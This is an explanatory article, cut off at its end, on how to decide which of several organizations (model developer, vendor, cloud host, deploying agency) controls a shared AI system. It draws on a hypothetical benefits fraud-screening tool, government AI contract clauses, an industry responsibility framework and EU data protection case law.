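# Determining who operates and controls an AI system that several organizations share

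## The organizations that share an AI system and the powers each holds

Operational control of an AI system is the power, at a given time, to start, direct, change or stop what the system does. When one company writes a program and runs it on its own machines for its own staff, that company clearly has this power. But for many AI systems, one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third supplies the computers, and a public agency or a business uses the result. If the system then cuts off someone's income by mistake, or breaks a rule, investigators have to establish which organizations could have caused the failure and which could have prevented it. People who study the question disagree even about which powers amount to control.

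When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Scholars call this the problem of "many hands", and it is older than AI. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers raise a particular form of the problem, since groups write software and often include parts that other groups wrote. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the contributors now often belong to separate organizations. In the 1990s, a software vendor built a bought component into its product and shipped the whole on a disk. Vendors now rent such components as online services, which the supplier keeps running and can change or withdraw long after the sale.

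### The parties

The *developer* trains the underlying model. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. A *fine-tuner* trains the model further for its own purpose, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The two often work together. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the developer supplies the base model and computing power, and the fine-tuner supplies the data and knowledge of its field. A *cloud host* owns and administers the machines the system runs on. The *vendor*, also called an integrator, builds a product on the model and sells it, and the *deploying organization* uses that product in its own work.

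One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, rents out machines and sells finished products. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the roles differently and lists six, including suppliers of training data and end users. Building a system in-house doesn't necessarily simplify matters, because in-house systems often rely on a network of outside contributors too (Brown, 2023, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*).

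### Where the model runs

Who holds which power depends heavily on where the model runs and who administers the machines. There are four common hosting arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model as its own service. The customer sends text over the internet, the developer's machines compute a reply, and the model's weights stay with the developer. Cobbe and colleagues point out that this keeps the system under the developer's control even when customers build it into products the developer doesn't know about. In the service agreement, the developer typically reserves the right to change or cancel the service at will and disclaims legal responsibility for what customers do with it.

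In another arrangement, a cloud platform runs the developer's model and sells access to it, so one company trains the model and another administers the machines. The division of labour varies even within one cloud. Microsoft tells its customers that their share of the work depends on whether they buy a finished application, a platform for building one, or only computing infrastructure.

Some customers, such as banks or defence ministries, may insist on having a copy of the model inside their own closed network, perhaps with no internet connection. The developer cannot monitor that copy or switch it off remotely.

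Finally, a developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, as Hopkins and colleagues note that EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI have done. Anyone can then host the model, and the developer may never learn who does. Open weights let outsiders inspect the model, but not the rest of the system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, warn that the instructions, filters and connections around an open model can stay as opaque as any closed product.

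### Seven powers

Operational control comes apart into at least seven powers, and a party can hold one without the others.

The deepest power is changing the model's weights, because this can alter its behaviour on every task. It is also slow and expensive compared with setting the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. Anyone with access to the prompt can rewrite it in minutes, and several organizations may do so at once. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the developer's baseline rules rank above the application builder's instructions, which rank above the user's preferences, and no party can see all of the others' text. *Position is Power* (2025) likewise observes that each company in a chain sees only the prompts it contributed.

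Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about how much control a system prompt gives the person who writes it. Some studies report that written instructions reduce unsafe outputs or enforce a company's policies. Others find that some models ignore the instructions, or follow the values they were trained on more reliably than those a customer writes down. Whoever writes the prompt does influence the system, but an investigator who reads "never reject a claim without evidence" in a prompt has learned what its author wanted, and would still have to check what the model did.

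Whoever connects tools and data decides what the model can look up and what it can do, such as opening a case file or sending a letter. Whoever grants accounts decides who may use the system and with what permissions. Reading prompts and outputs changes nothing by itself, but a party that cannot read them will have trouble noticing that anything has gone wrong. Different organizations can stop the system in different ways: a developer can withdraw a model, a cloud host can suspend an account, and a customer can tell its staff to stop logging in.

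The last power is acting on the system's output, for example by refusing a loan or sending an inspector. This happens outside the software, and it is usually the step that directly affects people.

### A benefits agency and its fraud-screening tool

In a hypothetical example of how these powers are divided, a state benefits agency buys a fraud-screening tool from a vendor. The tool reads each new claim and returns a risk score from 0 to 100 with a short written reason. It uses a developer's general-purpose language model, which the vendor has fine-tuned on old case files and which runs on a third company's cloud. When a score passes 80, a caseworker at the agency can suspend payment until the claimant sends more documents.

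| Power | Developer | Vendor (and fine-tuner) | Cloud company | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Base model only | Fine-tuned version only | Stores the files; contract forbids changes | No |
| Set the system prompt | Trained in baseline rules that rank above it | Writes it | No | No |
| Connect tools and data | No | Builds the connections | No | Chooses which of its databases to open |
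| Grant accounts | No | Opens the agency's account | Opens the vendor's account | Gives caseworkers their logins |
| Read prompts and outputs | No | Yes | Technically able; contract restricts it | Scores and reasons only |
| Stop the system | Can withdraw the model, with notice | Can switch off the tool | Can suspend the vendor's account | Can stop using it |
| Act on the output | No | No | No | Yes |

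No party holds all seven powers. The vendor holds the most, but it cannot suspend a payment or alter the base model that it fine-tuned. The agency can suspend payments, the one power that directly hurts a claimant, but it has little say over how the score is produced. All four parties can stop the system in some sense, but the consequences differ greatly. If the cloud company suspends the vendor's account, for example, every agency that uses the tool loses it.

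Suppose that wrongful suspensions triple in March, after each organization has made changes it could truthfully describe as small. In February the developer retired the old version of its model, so the vendor repeated its fine-tuning on the new one. The vendor also added an instruction to the system prompt to treat gaps in employment records as a warning sign. Meanwhile, the agency connected a new wage database that was full of gaps, and its caseworkers, behind on their files, stopped reading the written reasons.

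*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a public register that records which participant controls each layer of a system, so that whoever controls a layer can be held liable for its failures. A register would save the investigators weeks, but it would not fully resolve the March case, because no single layer failed and the damage came from the interaction of four ordinary changes.

### Why each party sees only its neighbours

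The people best placed to prevent those suspensions would have needed to know about all four changes, and probably none of them did. Each party has what Cobbe and colleagues call an *accountability horizon*, the point in the supply chain beyond which it cannot see. An organization generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with in turn. Beyond that, it often knows nothing, not even who is involved.

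In the benefits case, the developer knows the cloud company and perhaps the vendor, but it does not know that a caseworker is using its model to decide whether a family gets paid this month. The agency knows the vendor and may know the developer's name, but it has never seen the system prompt or the files used for fine-tuning. The claimant sees only a letter from the agency.

Commercial secrecy explains part of this, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds two causes that disclosure rules would not fix. A supplier may not realize that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, leaving upstream suppliers with nothing to disclose. Chains also change from one run to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a camera system that sends an image to an outside face-recognition service only when it detects a face, so the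 full list of participants may become clear only afterward. They suggest that suppliers could check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, but concede that this would let suppliers see only a step or two further along the chain.

They conclude that typically no one actor has overall control of a supply chain. They don't claim that it is always wrong to hold a single organization accountable, and they stress that power along the chain is uneven. A large provider can withstand the loss of one customer, while the customer may be unable to operate without the provider.

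People who see only part of an AI system can easily believe that someone else is responsible for it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged possible harms but usually thought that addressing them was someone else's job. One compared his work to making equipment for producing pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. Another, who packaged translation models as demonstrations, thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. The technical lead at a firm building virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

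Their conduct sometimes contradicted this. The same technical lead described how his company vetted its customers. A team at another firm disliked its assignment to track garment workers' movements on video and neglected the project until the client left. Some engineers evidently had more power than the official division of labour gave them. The sample is small, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and the study predates ChatGPT, so the interviews are better evidence that the attitude exists than of how common it is. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes the same habit among companies, where the cloud provider blames its tenant and the application team blames the limits of the model.

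### How large the network is

Real networks are far bigger than the four-organization one in the benefits example, and until recently there was little systematic record of who supplied whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) set out to build one from public documents. They started with 36 large model providers and ran automated Google searches for each company's partnerships and deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then had a language model read every page twice and record which organizations had ties to each other and of what kind.

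The researchers identified about 9,700 participants in more than 13,000 documents. After they removed rarely mentioned names and unclear relationships, 4,520 participants remained, with 37,472 ties between them, counting a tie once for each month in which it appeared. Among the 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies, the best-connected tenth held about 80% of the ties. That share was 84.6% for ties concerning models and 85.5% for those concerning computing and hardware. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the most connected. US federal agencies ranked near the very bottom on a measure of how far upstream an organization sits, and the invented benefits agency would rank in roughly the same place.

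The individual records look reliable. Cen and colleagues checked 50 at random against the original pages and found 45 correct in all five details they examined. Four could not be checked, and one listed an established relationship as merely proposed. The overall pattern of links calls for more caution. The search began with the names of 36 big developers, so it would tend to put big developers at the centre, and Cen and colleagues say this skews their rankings. Private deals are missing, and about four-fifths of the links rest on a single document.

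The links are also of limited use for questions of control, because they show that one company supplies or invests in another but don't show who can edit a prompt or read a log. For example, one entry records that ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, reaches OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. An investigator could learn from this which three companies to call, but not which of them could have stopped a particular output. The entries also go out of date. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, but by April 2026 one report described their partnership as no longer exclusive, so any answer about who controls a system needs a date.

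### Who needs the answer, and for what

An investigator starts with a harm and works backwards. For the March suspensions, the investigator has to find out which version of the model was running on a given day, what the system prompt contained, who had changed it, and who approved each suspension. Several organizations hold these records, and each has its own reasons to hand them over slowly.

Auditors usually start work before anything has gone wrong, and need to know which parts to test and whose permission to get. Neumann and Singh find that auditors currently examine mostly either the bare model or the finished application, and overlook what happens in between. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis,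 a model drafts a therapeutic reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Testing the model alone would miss this, and testing the whole application might catch the bad result without showing which company's component to fix.

A regulator has to name a responsible party in advance, because a legal duty achieves little unless it falls on someone able to carry it out. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' article in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, observes that most proposed rules assume such a party exists. Statutes do assign roles. The EU AI Act separates model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, and data protection law separates controllers from processors. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think the law can cope with many roles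 as long as someone is liable in the end. They are concerned that the lines between the roles have blurred, so that courts and regulators must reconstruct who modified what, at considerable expense, before they can divide responsibility.

There are four competing views on how to determine who controls a shared AI system. On the first, the contract settles it, because the parties agreed in writing who would run what. On the second, control belongs to whoever actually decides why and how to use the system, whatever the contract says, which in the benefits case points towards the agency. A third, more technical view is that control lies with whoever can inspect the system, change it or stop it, regardless of what anyone signed or intended. On the broadest view, everyone who shaped or modified the model shares control of it, including a developer that has never heard of the agency.

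## The view that the contract settles who is in control

People who buy and sell AI systems usually look to the signed contracts to settle who is in control, and this has clear advantages. A contract assigns duties before anything goes wrong, so each organization can price and insure its own share of the risk. Suppose the vendor of the fraud-screening tool expects one serious failure every ten years, at a cost of $500,000. If the contract makes the vendor bear that cost, the vendor can add about $50,000 a year to its price, or pay an insurer somewhat more than that to carry the risk. If nobody knows who would pay, the vendor and the agency may both insure against the same accident, or neither may. Written roles also make it clear who has to monitor what. A vendor that has promised to report model changes needs someone to track them, and an agency that has kept the final say over suspensions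 needs caseworkers who read the reasons given for each one.

Another argument for this view is that control requires permission, which comes from the contract. A thief with a stolen password can rewrite a system prompt, but few people would call the thief the tool's operator. The vendor's engineer can make the same edit, but does so with permission under the contract. Likewise, the cloud company could technically read every claimant's file, but its contract restricts this. On this view, a power that its holder isn't allowed to use is a security problem and shouldn't count as control.

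Technology companies rely on contracts being predictable. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed in the AI developer Anthropic's suit against the US defense department, describes commercial contracting as a practice on which government and industry have relied for decades. The associations warn that companies will reconsider selling to the government if officials can turn a disagreement about terms into a finding that the seller is a security risk. The associations represent sellers, but buyers also need to know what they have bought.

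### The clauses an auditor reads

The relevant clauses are easy to find in US federal contracts because the government publishes its standard terms. In April 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies, in memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI, to settle data ownership in the contract, to forbid vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, and to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government, then wrote a standard clause for AI contracts, publishing drafts in March and June 2026 and a final text that autumn.

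The final text of the clause took effect on October 19, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data pass through the model. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation" from its own regulations, so it operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

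An auditor would probably start with the *role designation*, which names each company's part in the system. A designation sometimes shows little more than what a company agreed to answer for. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out the four roles in GSA's June draft. A developer trains the model or makes it available, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product. Under these definitions, the fraud-tool vendor would be both integrator and service provider. GSA deleted all four definitions from the final text.

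In its *usage policy*, the developer claims a say in what customers do with the model. That claim has practical effect only if the developer can detect breaches and respond to them. An auditor also has to check whether another document overrides the policy. GSA's final clause takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

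*Notice of model changes* shows who can alter the system without asking. According to Will, GSA's final clause gives the contractor seven days to disclose a material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. In the benefits case, this clause might have produced no notice, because the vendor considered its new fine-tuning and new prompt instruction small changes and might have recognized a loss of accuracy only after suspensions had tripled.

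A right to test the new model would have helped the agency more. In the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days before replacing a major version and 15 days before a minor one. The agency could have used those 30 days to run January's claims through both models and compare the scores. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the final clause combines notice with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer, and advises private companies to copy this structure.

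*Log access and audit rights* show who was in a position to notice a problem. GSA's March draft required contractors to log any human access to government data and make those logs visible to the government. It also let the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually used it, and required contractors to summarize the steps the system took to answer a question, including which model handled the request. But contractors had to preserve logs only for 90 days after a security incident, so the duty did not cover a wrongful suspension. The June draft added that contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. An agency with those rights could have measured how often the fraud tool was wrong, but might not have learned why.

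An *indemnity* is one party's promise to cover another's losses. It shows who agreed to pay, which people easily mistake for evidence of who could have prevented the loss. A rich company may accept a risk it can't influence because it can afford the losses, and may charge for accepting it. GSA's clause has a narrower provision on costs. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor owes the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order, or at most $500,000 on a $2 million order.

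*Suspension and exit terms* come closest to describing control directly, because they concern the power to stop using the system. GSA's June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had fixed its performance. The final text lets the government suspend use at any time, with no such limit. Whether an agency can use that right in practice depends on the exit terms. The March draft required tools for exporting all government data in open formats, so that another supplier could rebuild the records. Without such tools, an agency that suspends its fraud tool may also lose its case history.

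### From developer to contractor to agency

Contract terms pass along the supply chain in both directions. The vendor accepts the developer's usage policy as a condition of using the model and copies the restrictions into its customer agreement with the agency. Government terms pass the other way. The agency signs with a *prime contractor*, here the vendor, which must write the same duties into its agreements with its own suppliers. Procurement lawyers call this *flowdown*. If the cloud company breaks one of those duties, the agency normally pursues the vendor, and the vendor pursues the cloud company.

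Both sets of terms bind the vendor, and they may conflict. Suppose the developer's policy forbids using its model in decisions about welfare benefits, but the agency's contract allows it. GSA's clause would override the policy in dealings between the agency and the vendor, but the developer could still close the vendor's account unless it had also accepted the clause. The vendor would therefore have promised the agency a use of the model that only the developer could allow.

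GSA changed its mind about how far up the supply chain its terms should apply. In March it made the prime contractor responsible for every "service provider", even one that had signed nothing with the government. In June it wrote a separate flowdown clause for each of the four roles. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that these duties would still apply to companies outside the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Someone who downloads published weights typically accepts a standard licence without dealing with anyone who could sign a new clause.

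Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote to GSA over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause largely takes this approach, since it covers only subcontractors that handle government data.

A data-based rule solves the signature problem but leaves out an important party. In the benefits example, the vendor runs its fine-tuned model on the cloud company's machines, so claimants' data never reach the developer. The rule would put duties on the cloud company, which changed nothing, but none on the developer, whose decision to retire the old model forced the vendor to repeat its fine-tuning.

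The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, report a material violation within 72 hours, and keep subcontractors' signed statements that they comply. These statements give an auditor good evidence of who accepted a duty, but only weak evidence that anyone performed it.

### "Any lawful use"

Developers' usage policies often forbid uses that the law allows. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved against such restrictions in an AI strategy memorandum instructing the department to put standard "any lawful use" language into its AI service contracts within 180 days. GSA's March draft contained a civilian counterpart, a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's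 public break with Anthropic.

Under an ordinary usage policy, a developer can object to a lawful use and cancel the service if the customer persists. An "any lawful use" term lets the customer choose the purpose and leaves the developer no contractual ground to object unless the use is illegal. The customer's own lawyers will usually be the first to judge whether a use is legal, so the customer also gains much of the power to interpret the one remaining limit.

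Signing such a clause does not change the model, which will go on refusing requests that training has made it likely to refuse. GSA's March draft, for example, prohibited refusals based on a supplier's "discretionary policies", but added that suppliers need not retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier could comply by deleting a restriction from the system prompt or switching off a filter. If the refusal came from training, no one had to change the model so that it would give the answer the agency was entitled to.

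Crowell & Moring report that GSA's second draft in June narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Under a contract for fraud screening, an agency could then use the tool to screen for fraud, but not to check claimants' immigration status.

An auditor can treat an "any lawful use" clause as strong evidence that the customer had authority over the system's purpose, but it provides little evidence of who wrote the prompt or who could read the outputs. If a defense contract includes this clause and the developer runs the service, the customer is free to choose the task, but the developer still has the technical ability to turn the service off.

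### The Coalition for Secure AI's allocation

Parties can start from a template instead of working out a new division of roles for every deal. The most detailed one is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in May. It divides a system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. It then assigns parts of each layer to types of organization. The framework borrows a distinction from project management, in which the *accountable* party answers for a result and the *responsible* party does the work. Its central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

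Some assignments of responsibility depend on what the customer buys. A customer that rents a platform or bare machines and builds its own application is accountable for the system prompt, but if it buys a finished application, the developer is accountable. In the benefits case, the vendor is accountable under both rules, because it rents from the cloud company and sells a finished tool to the agency.

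| Part of the system | Accountable party under CoSAI | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the underlying model | Model provider | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | Model provider, with the application developer responsible | Developer or vendor, depending on the definition |
| System prompt of a finished application | Application developer | Vendor |
| Data connections | Application developer, with the customer responsible | Vendor, with the agency doing part of the work |
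| Computing infrastructure | Platform provider | Cloud company |
| Accounts and access | Customer, with the platform provider responsible | Agency, with the cloud company doing part of the work |
| Training of users | Customer, with the application developer responsible | Agency, with the vendor doing part of the work |

This view lets the investigators of the March suspensions start quickly. Under it, the vendor is responsible for the instruction about gaps in employment records, and the agency is responsible for the caseworkers who stopped reading the reasons.

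Responsibility for fine-tuning is harder to assign. Read literally, the table makes the developer responsible for training that the vendor carried out on case files the developer never saw. But CoSAI's definition of a model provider also includes any organization that significantly modifies a model for distribution, and under that definition the vendor is responsible for its own fine-tuning. The second reading seems fairer, but the framework allows both, so a contract would still have to specify which one applies.

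Accountability for the wage database is similarly unclear. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for data connections, which points to the vendor. But in its worked example of a chatbot that leaks personal data, the deploying organization is accountable for defining which data the chatbot can access, which points to the agency.

CoSAI makes exceptions to its rule of one accountable party. It marks documents that an application retrieves on a managed platform as "shared", and it divides accountability for highly autonomous agents between the agent's provider and the application developer. These exceptions are reasonable, but they cover the cases where an investigator would most want to identify a single accountable party.

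No row of the table covers how the February changes combined, either. CoSAI makes those who govern AI within the acquiring organization responsible for assigning accountability across all the layers and for reviewing incidents. Here that would be the agency, the party that has never seen the system prompt. It could do this job only if its contract gave it the right to see what the others had changed.

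The framework has no legal force of its own. A vendor and an agency that adopt its template share a vocabulary, but the template binds them only if they write it into their agreement. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy, and recommends that contracts spell out the consequences of failure.

### Where the contract gives out

The claimants who lost their payments in March signed no contract with any of the four organizations. A clause making the vendor liable for errors may determine who reimburses the agency afterwards, but it can't take away a right that the law gives the claimant, and courts have their own rules for dividing damages. CoSAI cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer C$812.02. The customer had dealt with Air Canada,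 and any agreement between the airline and a chatbot supplier would not have bound him.

Some rights are also hard to use. The agency may be free to suspend the fraud tool at any time, but if it has let go of the staff who screened claims by hand, it would then have to pay every claim unchecked or pay none. An office also gains little from a right to run tests if nobody there can design one. Bargaining power matters too, since GSA can write a clause that overrides its suppliers' terms, whereas a small vendor usually accepts a large developer's terms unchanged.

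The most serious objection is that a contract's labels can stop matching what people do. The fraud tool's contract might describe its score as advice and the caseworker as the decision-maker. But by March the caseworkers had stopped reading the reasons, and if they were suspending payment whenever a score passed 80, the score alone determined who lost money, and the contract's description would be wrong.

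Ownership can also change while the parties named in the contract stay the same. In its June request for comments, GSA asked whether the clause dealt with foreign control of a model, where changes could affect government decisions "without changing the contracting entity". The same gap exists without a foreign owner. A vendor can replace the model inside its product, or a new parent company can take over the vendor, and the agency's contract will still name the same supplier.

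These objections show that the contract doesn't settle who is in control, but it is still evidence of who had authority. A log might show that a vendor employee added the instruction about employment gaps on February 12, but the entry would be the same whether or not the employee was allowed to add it. If the contract let the vendor edit the prompt freely, the agency had given the vendor that decision. If the contract required the agency's approval and the vendor never asked, the vendor exceeded its authority. If the agency approved the edit without reading it, the agency shares the blame.

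A clause that the parties argued over is better evidence of who is in control than standard terms that a customer accepted with a click, because each party must have thought about the power in question. Standard terms mostly reflect what the developer's lawyers preferred. Suppose the agency's negotiators struck out a sentence that let the tool suspend payments automatically, and added a requirement that a caseworker approve each suspension. The agency could hardly claim afterwards that the decision was the vendor's, even if its caseworkers approved every suspension without looking.

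## The view that control belongs to whoever decides why and how the system is used

Since 1995, European data protection law has placed responsibility on whoever decides why and how to use people's data, whatever their contract calls them. The stronger party often writes the contract, so if its labels determined who was responsible, a large supplier could word the contract to avoid responsibility. Investigators who take the same view of an AI system ask who actually chose to use it for a task and who chose how it would work.

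The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a *controller* as whoever, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. *Processing* covers almost anything done with the data, including storing or deleting it. A *processor* is a separate organization that handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. Organizations that determine the purposes and means together are *joint controllers*. A controller carries most of the legal duties, such as having a legal ground for using the data and being able to show that it complied.

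### The steps of the test

In *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), the European Data Protection Board tells regulators how to apply these definitions. It says the roles follow from what each party actually does and are "not negotiable".

If the benefits agency were in an EU country, an investigator following the Board's guidance would start by separating the operations, because one organization can be a controller for some and a processor for others. Storing claims, fine-tuning the model on old case files and scoring new claims could each have a different controller. The Board also warns against dividing the operations too finely, since steps that look separate when examined individually may form one set of operations with a shared purpose.

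The investigator would then check whether a law already settles who the controller is. A statute sometimes names one, but more often it gives a public body a task that the body can't carry out without personal data. In the Board's example, a municipal authority that pays welfare benefits is the controller of applicants' financial data even if the statute doesn't call it one. The investigator would therefore not need to read the benefits agency's contract with the vendor to conclude that the agency is a controller for the scoring of claims.

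Where no law settles the matter, the Board tells investigators to ask why the processing takes place and who decided on it. The contract is useful evidence, and they can follow it if they have no reason to doubt it. But a party that in fact decides why and how data is processed is a controller even if the contract calls it a processor. A controller doesn't need to see the data either. For example, a company that commissions market research, supplies the questions and receives only statistics is still a controller of the personal data behind them.

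A controller must decide the "why" and at least part of the "how". The Board says only the controller may decide the *essential means*: which data to use, about whom and for how long, and who may see them. A processor may choose the *non-essential means*, such as software and detailed security measures. A payroll company that picks its own software is still a processor as long as the employer tells it whom to pay, how much and when.

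This distinction is hard to apply to the February changes in the fraud tool. Connecting the wage database was a choice about which data to use, so that decision belongs to the agency. Moving to the developer's new model looks like a choice of software, which the vendor could make as a processor. The vendor's instruction to treat employment gaps as a warning sign is harder to classify, because it may have required no new data but affected whose payments stopped. An investigator could argue that it was essential, since the Board defines essential means as those closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing. However, the Board's examples are mostly services such as payroll bureaus, call centres and cloud storage, where changing the software rarely affects who gets paid.

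A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, and breaks the law by going beyond its instructions. If the vendor fine-tuned its model on the agency's case files to sell a better product to other agencies, it would be a controller for the fine-tuning. It could still be a processor when it scored the agency's claims.

Organizations become joint controllers by deciding together or by making what the Board calls *converging decisions*, which are separate decisions that complement each other and are both necessary for the processing. In the Board's example, a recruitment firm looks for candidates both in its own database and among the CVs an employer has received. The firm and the employer are joint controllers of the search, even though they never formally decided anything together. The firm alone controls its database, and the employer alone controls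 the interviews and hiring. Each joint controller must have some purpose of its own, so a company whose only interest is its fee remains a processor.

### How the EU's court widened joint control

The idea of converging decisions comes from rulings of the EU's highest court. In the first, Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies that stayed active for two years on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its visitors. The service was free, and its terms could not be negotiated. In November 2011 a German regulator ordered the company to deactivate the page because neither it nor Facebook had told visitors about the data collection. The company replied that the regulator should have acted against Facebook, since the company had neither commissioned Facebook's data processing nor been able to influence it.

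The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018) that Facebook was the main decision-maker, but held the company that ran the fan page jointly responsible. By setting parameters for its target audience, the company took part in determining why and how Facebook processed visitors' data. It could ask for figures on visitors' age, relationships or buying habits, for example, and so request the processing that produced them. The court added that using someone else's platform did not exempt the company from its own obligations, and that joint responsibility would protect visitors more completely.

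A business that sets up a chatbot on a developer's service is in a similar position. It accepts fixed terms and can't see how the model works, but it chooses the audience and the task. The ruling suggests that forwarding complaints to the developer doesn't end the business's responsibility for them.

A year later the court had to decide how far such responsibility extends. Fashion ID, an online clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made visitors' browsers send data to Facebook, even if the visitors never clicked it and had no Facebook account. The retailer could not control what data the browsers sent or what Facebook did with it.

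The court nevertheless found that the retailer was a joint controller of the collection and transmission. It reasoned that Fashion ID had "a decisive influence" on the means because it embedded the button knowing that it collected data, and the transmission would not have happened otherwise. It also reasoned that the two companies decided the purposes together, because the transmission served the economic interests of both. Fashion ID wanted publicity for its goods, and Facebook wanted the data. But the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *The operator of a website that features a Facebook 'Like' button* (2019), held that Fashion ID was not a controller of what Facebook later did with the data. The retailer had to inform visitors about the collection and, where the law required consent, obtain it for that part alone. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had proposed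 such a limit in December 2018 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018).

Lawyers disagree about how restrictive this is. De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021), in *Fashion ID and Decisively Influencing Facebook Plugins*, welcome the word "decisive" as a wise restriction on earlier rulings, in which influence alone seemed enough. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The perils of plug-ins for website operators*, concludes that the threshold for joint control is low.

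The answer matters for AI supply chains. If a company were a joint controller whenever the processing would not have happened without it, every organization in the benefits example would be one, including the cloud company. Requiring a joint controller to have its own purpose for the processing excludes the cloud company, whose only interest in the claimants' files is payment for storing them.

### The Royal Free hospitals and DeepMind

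The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had applied the older and simpler version of the test in a 2017 case involving the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public hospital trust, and DeepMind, Google's AI company. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the trust signed an agreement on September 30, 2015 that covered about 1.6 million partial patient records, with identifying details of people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. In November DeepMind began using the records for safety tests of Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to signs of acute kidney injury.

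After a year-long investigation, the ICO found that patients had not been adequately informed. It also rejected the argument that the tests were part of patients' "direct care", which would have implied their consent. DeepMind said it was only a processor. Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham agreed, and wrote to the trust that it had kept its responsibilities as controller throughout. The ICO's *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) therefore names the trust as the party that failed to comply. The ICO imposed no fine, and the trust signed an undertaking to correct the failings while it continued to use the app.

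This result was sensible if the test is who decided to use the patients' records. *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, by lawyers at A&O Shearman, calls DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring" and points out that the trust would have committed most of the same failings if it had written and tested the software itself.

The evidence about who decided what was weaker than the result suggests. DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) say in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the company acted on the trust's instructions throughout. But they admit that the 2015 agreement, which the parties replaced in 2016, could have been "much more detailed" about the project and the rules for handling patient data. A processor is supposed to follow instructions, and a vague agreement makes it hard for an outsider to check whether the processor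 followed them.

DeepMind also had a commercial interest in the tests succeeding, and it later signed agreements for Streams with other hospital trusts. Under the Board's later guidance, that interest probably wouldn't have made it a joint controller, because commercial benefit alone doesn't count as a purpose. The answer would have been less clear if DeepMind had used the records to develop other products, but A&O Shearman's lawyers note that nobody suggested it had.

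### Generative AI

By 2024 the ICO was much less willing to treat an AI developer as only a processor. That August it consulted on how to divide the roles of controller and processor when one organization uses a generative model that another has trained. It was concerned with *closed-access* models, which customers can use only as a service.

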